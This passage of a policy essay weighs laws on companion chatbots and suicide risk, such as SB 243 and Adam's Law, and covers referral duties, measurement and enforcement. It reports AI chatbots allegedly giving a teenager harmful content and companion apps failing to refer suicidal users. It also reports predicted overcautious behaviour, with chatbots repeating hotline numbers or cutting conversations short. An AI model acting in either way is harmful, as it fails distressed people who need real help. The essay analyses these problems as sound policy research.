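The poor reply in the biology example would probably satisfy SB 243, because it contained no harmful content and named a crisis service. A reply would not satisfy the law if it left out the crisis service's number, even if it asked the girl whether she was thinking about killing herself and helped her write to her aunt.

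*When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on companion chatbots, criticises laws like SB 243 for emphasising disclosures and written protocols, arguing that a distressed teenager's safety depends on how the chatbot behaves. In a *JAMA* commentary, *Mitigating Suicide Risk for Minors Involving AI Chatbots*, Cohen and De Freitas (2025) credit SB 243 with making companion chatbots safer, but discuss its limits and recommend further steps, especially for minors.

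Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that companies will respond to SB 243 by having chatbots repeat the 988 hotline number at any hint of distress or end the conversation. Under SB 243, an injured person must show that a violation caused the injury, so the article overstates the legal risk when it describes liability for any company whose conversation is later linked to harm. Still, a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and a fixed message is easier to defend in court than a long conversation.

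SB 243's wording gives cautious lawyers another reason to prefer a fixed message. Companies must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this could include the question "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", which clinicians recommend asking. Adam's Law is clearer. It requires companies to reduce the risk of statements that promote suicide to a child, which a direct question doesn't do. It also bars most chatbots from trying to diagnose a child's mental health, but asking about suicidal thoughts isn't a diagnosis.

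The annual referral count could also make a poor service look good. If every flag in the imaginary service produced a referral, most referrals would come from false alarms. If the detector then got worse and missed half of the people at risk, the total would fall by only 6%. The report wouldn't show that hundreds more people had gone without help, or whether anyone had used the crisis line number.

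SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but Hanson knows of no widely validated, highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Companies may also have to keep more sensitive data to detect risk. In Washington State, even a company's inference from a chat about someone's mental health can count as protected health data.

Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* favours giving companies more legal protection. It points out that many people avoid professional help, and that 30 Replika users said the app had helped them avoid suicide. Those accounts are a reason not to ban supportive conversations, but they don't show that companies would make these conversations safer if they faced fewer lawsuits.

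### The case for an enforceable minimum

A regulator can easily check whether a chatbot refers users to a crisis service. An investigator can pose as a suicidal user, send the same messages to ten apps and record which ones name a service that works. It is much harder to prove that a reply wasn't warm enough or asked the wrong question, especially when clinicians disagree about what counts as a good reply. JCOTS notes that state attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce these laws, which makes a simple test more valuable.

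The minimum requirement, a referral, would also change companion apps far more than general assistants. In MIRROR-Eval conversations about suicidal planning, companion apps rarely gave a referral, while general assistants nearly always did.

A duty to refer would have applied directly to one of the two best-known lawsuits, in which Garcia alleged that Character.AI offered her son no help. In the other, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful content alongside referrals, so a duty to prevent such content would have mattered more.

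Adam's Law is meant to go beyond this minimum by requiring companies to assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must summarise their test results and cite the public benchmarks they consulted. But the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require tests of long conversations. A company could therefore rely on tests of single messages, even though Anthropic's results showed that a model can do well on those but much worse in longer conversations.
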